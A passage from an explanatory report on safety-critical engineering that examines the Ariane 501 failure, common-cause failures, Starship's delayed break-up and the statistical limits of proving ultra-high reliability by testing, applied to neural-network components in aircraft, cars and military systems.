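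The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a routine from the older Ariane 4. The routine aligned the units before lift-off, and on the Ariane 4 it kept running for a while afterwards so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. It had no purpose on the Ariane 5 once the rocket was flying. The failure then unfolded like this:

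1. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than the Ariane 4, so one of the routine's results became unusually large.
2. The backup unit tried to convert the number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
3. The active unit did the same in the next data cycle. Each cycle lasted 72 milliseconds.
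4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
5. The rocket turned sharply, and air pressure began to tear it apart.

The designers had planned for random hardware faults. If a component burns out in one unit, switching to the other works well. But a design error affects both units as soon as they receive the same input, and in this case it shut down two computers that had no hardware faults.

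ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that a sensor should never stop sending its best available data. An approximate orientation would have been far more useful to the Ariane's computer than a diagnostic code. The data would also need to be marked as approximate so that a runtime monitor could widen its margins.

One backstop, the self-destruct system, did work. It fired when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna near the launch pad. The rocket's physical break-up triggered the system, so it did not need correct data from the inertial units.

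### The cost of a shared cause

A *common-cause failure* is one event or error that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both:

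5% × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million

The remaining independent failures add only about 0.009 in a million. The pair is therefore about 500 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. The usual ways of improving it have very different effects:

| Design | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 5 in a million |
| Three channels, the same 5% disabling all of them | 5 in a million |
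| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared | 0.5 in a million |
| Two channels, 0.5% shared | 0.5 in a million |

Adding a third channel of the same kind barely improves reliability. Cutting the shared failures to a tenth is as useful as making both channels ten times more reliable, and may be easier. Giving each channel its own power supply could be enough.

The same problem affects the cargo drone in the previous section, whose planner issued a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. If 1% of those commands came from an error that also made the monitor fail, such as a mistake in a map both systems use, the combined failure rate would rise from 1 in 100 million hours to about 1 in 100,000.

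Engineers can estimate the shared fraction for hardware from records of past failures, but software designers have much less evidence to work from. When two identical programs receive the same inputs, as on the Ariane 5, a design error affects both, so the shared fraction is effectively 100%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One possible solution is to have separate teams write the programs, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

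Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Programmers can make mistakes on the same inputs without copying each other, because some inputs, such as points that lie almost in a straight line, are harder to handle. Sometimes they make different mistakes that show up on the same input.

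Critics objected that students working on one small problem may not represent professional teams. The factor of ten shouldn't be treated as a constant. But Knight and Leveson needed only one good counterexample to show that engineers can't assume programs will fail independently just because different people wrote them. They did not claim that multiple versions are useless, and most inputs that made one program fail in their experiment did not make the others fail.

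The problem may be worse for neural networks, because they can have the same gaps in their training images as well as facing the same difficult task. The case for independence is stronger for a backstop that works on a different physical principle, like the breaking links on the Ariane 5, than for a second program or network.

### Starship's late break-up

A separate safety system can also issue the right command and still not stop the vehicle in time. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path on its first full test flight. The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX that the autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay". The letter doesn't give the length of the delay, but Elon Musk said the system took nearly a minute to destroy the rocket (Fortune, 2023).

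According to SpaceX, all the detonators fired as expected. The rules, sensors and command therefore seem to have worked, and the problem was the explosives' effect on the rocket. A second termination unit would not have helped, because it would have sent the same command to the same charges. The end-to-end ground test would not have revealed the problem either, because it does not include the explosives.

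At an impact-point speed of 2 km per second, a minute's delay would use up 120 km of safety margin. Starship was tumbling, which probably kept its impact point from moving steadily in one direction, but safety staff can't count on every failing rocket to tumble.

The FAA accepted a list of 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX says it improved and requalified the system. When the upper stage broke a mission rule on the next flight, in November 2023, SpaceX reported that the system triggered and the vehicle broke up. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from a single flight.

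### Can a specification be complete?

Engineers can search systematically for some gaps in a specification. They can check that every input has a defined response, even if its value is far outside the expected range, and that every stored reading has a maximum age. A one-second limit would have prevented a touchdown reading about a minute old from shutting down the Mars lander's engines.

A specification can pass these checks and still be wrong. The Ariane 5 specification defined a response to a failed conversion, which was to shut down the unit. The Patriot's criteria produced a definite classification for the Tornado. In both cases, the designers had written rules for different circumstances from the ones that arose.

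Supporters of written rules can reply that a specification only has to cover a stated set of conditions, provided the vehicle stays within them. The Ariane board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits, which would have shown that the new rocket's trajectory was outside the old software's limits. An operational design domain for a neural network is the same idea.

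The difficulty is in choosing the conditions. Engineers can prove that a specification covers every condition on a list, but not that the list is complete. Operators often know about conditions that the designers left out. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only in the final tests, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. The Patriot's history fits this argument quite well. In 1992, 11 years before the accidents, Hawley warned the Army's developers about relying on the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

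### Poor methods or poor application?

Defenders of the existing methods say these accidents happened because people applied the methods badly. The loss of Mars Polar Lander is their best evidence. The engineers had the right rule but lost it, and repeating a test after fixing the equipment, which is standard practice, might well have revealed the fault.

Known methods could also have caught the mistake behind the Ariane 5 failure. The project partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the inertial units' specification, and the full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the units. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) disputes the board's emphasis on software engineering and blames system engineering instead, but known methods could have caught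 the mistake in either case.

The 737 MAX only partly supports the defence. Updating the documents would have given the FAA a better chance to challenge the design, but the classification also depended on an estimate of how quickly pilots would react, which better documents couldn't make correct. Similarly, more realistic tests of Starship's charges could have revealed the delay, but someone first had to doubt that the charges would work quickly.

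The Patriot accidents support the defence least. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its training and rules of engagement. Tighter criteria would have helped, but might have let through a real missile of an unexpected type.

Even when an accident happened because a team misapplied the methods, a regulator can't assume that the next team will apply them perfectly. The inquiry board for the failed Ariane launch praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents. Before the Mars landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed an early engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the manufacturer's description of the software satisfied them. The Remote Agent team's model checking missed a fault because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check. A safety case should allow for such lapses, because they affect how well the methods work in practice.

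### If the component had been a neural network

The Patriot's error rates and the common-cause arithmetic apply unchanged to learned components, because they don't depend on how a component works. Requirements for training data can also get lost, much as one did on the Mars mission. For example, an engineer's request for images of haze might never reach the people taking the pictures.

A fault in a neural network would be much harder to investigate and fix. The Ariane investigators recovered both inertial units, read their memories and found the exact instruction that failed. Engineers on the next Mars lander corrected the touchdown software with one line of code. Investigators could reproduce a network's mistake by replaying a camera image through it, but developers would have to retrain the network to fix the mistake, which might introduce others.

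Recent accidents involving uncrewed military vehicles would be a more direct test, but public accounts of their causes tend to lack detail. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters attributed this and another drone boat accident to a mix of software failures and human error. This explanation is too general to show whether the rules were wrong, the sensors failed or a backstop didn't act.

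## How much safety can tests and flight hours demonstrate?

Accident reports show how safeguards fail, but engineers have to count failures over many hours of operation to learn how often. Anyone who would judge a learned component by the finished system's performance depends on these counts. Critics who prefer proof or control over the development process argue that nobody can collect enough hours for the worst hazards, and the arithmetic largely supports them.

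### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has just done so, the highest rate we can't yet rule out is the one that would have given this result only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After *n* failure-free hours, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* per hour. The table applies this bound to the civil limits for three assurance levels, assuming a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

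| Level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

One failure during testing raises the number of hours required in the first row by more than half, to about 474,000. The rule also assumes that the system never changes, that test conditions match service conditions, and that somebody notices every failure.

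### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

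The two NASA researchers then examined possible shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

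Another shortcut is to combine several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness made them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

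Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is:

t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million.

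They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has produced ten products and all ten met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss its target. A proof covers a formal description of the product, which may not match the real world. Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but not dramatically more.

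Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on how much safety tests can demonstrate: one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

### Starting with some confidence

Assessors usually have some opinion of a system before it is tested. A company that has proved its monitor correct and followed a demanding process should need to do less testing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can take this into account, but the assessor has to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which almost nobody can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". It then uses the least favourable distribution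 of failure rates that fits the statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. American drivers in 2013 caused about one death per 92 million miles, and the researchers asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car was at least as safe. The rule of three gives 275 million. Now let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car has met a goal 100 times better than human drivers. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it very hard to detect. The distance needed is then:

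miles = ln( 19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ ) ÷ (human rate − goal rate)

The 19 comes from the final odds the assessor wants, which are 95 to 5. The car needs to drive 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The second figure is more than the rule of three requires.

The same formula helps much less with airliners. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system is 100 times better than one failure in a billion hours, the fleet in the table still needs about 250 years. An assessor who is 95% confident needs no testing, because that is already the required confidence. So for level A functions, nearly all the confidence has to exist before the test begins, and the dispute becomes about what justifies the 90% or 95%.

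Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable, but Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses are often wrong when they claim a system is as safe as required. Careless record-keeping can also lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for logs that show when a monitor made a mistake but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

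### Testing faster than real time

A computer can also run tests much faster than an aircraft can fly, but how much this helps depends on how often the software has to act. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A program that handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls typically do, would still need over a million years of testing. One that acts once a month would need 16 days, because each test represents a month of service. A program that chooses an emergency landing site might benefit in this way. But something also has to check each answer, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that when simulated tests are easy to run, the main doubt becomes whether to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

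*Rare-event simulation* concentrates the tests on dangerous conditions and then corrects for how seldom they occur. Suppose a runway detector fails only when low sun coincides with a wet runway, on one approach in 100,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 such approaches and the detector fails on 20:

20/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 5 million

Ordinary random simulation would need 5 million approaches on average to produce one failure. The shortcut works only if the simulated images are realistic, one in 100,000 is the right frequency, and the detector doesn't also fail in a condition nobody thought to simulate.

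Estimates of failure probability depend heavily on how often each condition is assumed to occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tests a neural runway detector on simulated approaches whose descent angles average 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On that assumption, about one approach in 22 is more than a degree too steep or too shallow. If the real standard deviation were 0.7, the proportion would be nearly one in six. The paper suggests learning these distributions from historical flight data, which would help with ordinary approaches but less with very rare ones.

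### Conventional software never took this test

DO-178C sets no failure probability for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes this omission as intentional. Littlewood and Strigini had summarised the previous edition, DO-178B, as requiring a tiny failure probability, acknowledging that nobody can prove it, and accepting weaker evidence instead. Some people called this summary a caricature.

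It is unfair to reject a neural network merely because nobody can demonstrate that it fails no more than once in a billion hours, since nobody can demonstrate that for Level A autopilot code either.

In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini treat good development practice as evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from claiming that it fails very rarely. A three-line pitch limit could be free of faults, but a network that misses the runway in one test image in 1,000 clearly isn't. The network's safety case therefore needs a failure rate, and the rule of three applies in full.

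This gives defenders of conventional code only limited support because, according to the same retrospective, there is little hard evidence of how often the recommended practices succeed. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least some cases. Ashmore doesn't expect standards to require this, because it won't be practical for every program, but he warns that teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

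### From images to flights

Developers usually measure a vision network's errors per image, but safety limits apply per flight or flight hour. A detector running at 30 images a second processes 108,000 an hour. If one bad image were enough to cause an accident, an error rate of one in a million per image would mean an accident about every nine hours. Most systems combine many images, so the actual accident rate depends on how the errors are grouped.

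Pai works through the conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign:

1. The safety assessment allows the network's part of the system to miss a sign on at most one flight in 5,000.
2. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Seven misses therefore mean no warning.
3. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.
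4. To estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, developers need 26,393 independent images.

At a 10% miss rate, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 independent images is about 1 in 20,000, well within the limit.

But successive images of the same sign are nearly identical. Suppose one sign in ten has low sun behind it, and the network misses those signs in all 12 images but never misses any others. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, so it meets the requirement in step 3. Yet it gives no warning at one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

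Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent. He argues that developers can use the calculation to set requirements but not to verify that the system meets them. They have to verify the per-flight limit with realistic image sequences. By the rule of three, that would take 15,000 separate taxi runs past a sign without a missed warning. An airline could collect these, but only because the hazard is minor and so the limit is loose.

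### New conditions and new weights

Flight hours count towards a safety claim only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same, though engineers can sometimes adjust for a change in surroundings. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Suppose a runway detector fails on one approach in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in haze. An airline with haze on 1% of its approaches would see about two failures in 10,000 approaches, and an airline with haze on 10% would see about 11. The second airline can still use the first airline's hours if someone recorded which approaches were hazy.

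Where engineers lack such detail, they tend to either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial credit. In their example, a driverless car has completed 1,000 winter scenarios without failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The winter scenarios then replace only about 120 new ones in summer. The researchers leave changes to the car itself for later work.

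Zhao and colleagues considered a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original. The old miles provide little evidence about whether the update made the car worse, so the assessor has to rule that out using miles driven by the new version.

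Retraining a neural network can leave the assessor with even less evidence, because it may change every weight and nobody can list the resulting changes in behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The only remedy they could see was to run the repaired program for a long time.

Suppose a company flies 100 drones for 3,000 hours each a year. The total of 300,000 hours would be enough to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. But if the company retrains the network every three months, no version flies more than 75,000 hours, and the lowest limit the company can support for any version is four failures in 100,000 hours. More years of flying won't lower that limit if the count of hours restarts with each version.

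Recorded images remain partly useful because developers can run the new network on them. Flights in which the old network steered the aircraft are harder to reuse, because the new network would have steered differently and received different images.

### Level C and a few hundred flights

The draft civil standard for learned components stops at level C. Whatever the committee's reasons, that is about the highest level at which measurement can provide most of the evidence of safety. A large drone operator could collect the 300,000 hours needed for level C in a year, but the 30 million needed for level B would take a big airline fleet a decade, and the 3 billion needed for level A are out of reach.

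An independent backstop can split a very small probability into two larger ones that testers can check. The cargo drone described earlier met its limit if the planner issued at most one dangerous command in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed at most one in 100,000 of those commands. The company could support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free flight hours and the second by feeding the monitor 300,000 dangerous commands, mostly in simulation. Testing whether the planner and the monitor fail independently would again take billions of hours, so the case for independence has to come from the design.

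Military programmes often have only a few hundred flights. Three hundred flights without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 100 flights. The 21 flights of the X-62A's dogfighting agents would support a limit of only about one in eight if the software had stayed the same throughout, but it changed. Auto GCAS had more trials because testers triggered it repeatedly. Its 1,670 successful pull-ups support a limit of about one failure in 560 pull-ups if each counts as a separate trial. If a fault would tend to affect every pull-up on a flight, the 103 flights are the better sample, and the limit is about one failure in 34 flights.

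Engineers estimated that the automatic gun at the airbase had a 1 in 200 chance each year of shooting down a friendly helicopter. If helicopters pass within range 1,000 times a year, that is one shootdown in 200,000 passes, and testers would need 600,000 safe passes to confirm it. A result of 300 safe passes would be consistent with a gun that shot down ten helicopters a year. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the analysis of the gun and its cut-out, and an official who accepts the risk should know that it has barely been tested.

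The services can still gather evidence after fielding a weapon by expanding its use gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this for driverless cars, called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which early restrictions limit harm while safe operation builds confidence. The gun might first track aircraft without firing, then fire only over an empty range, and later defend a base with little friendly air traffic. Each stage would add evidence about the same network, but a new enemy tactic could make some of it irrelevant, and retraining the network in response could make much of the rest doubtful.
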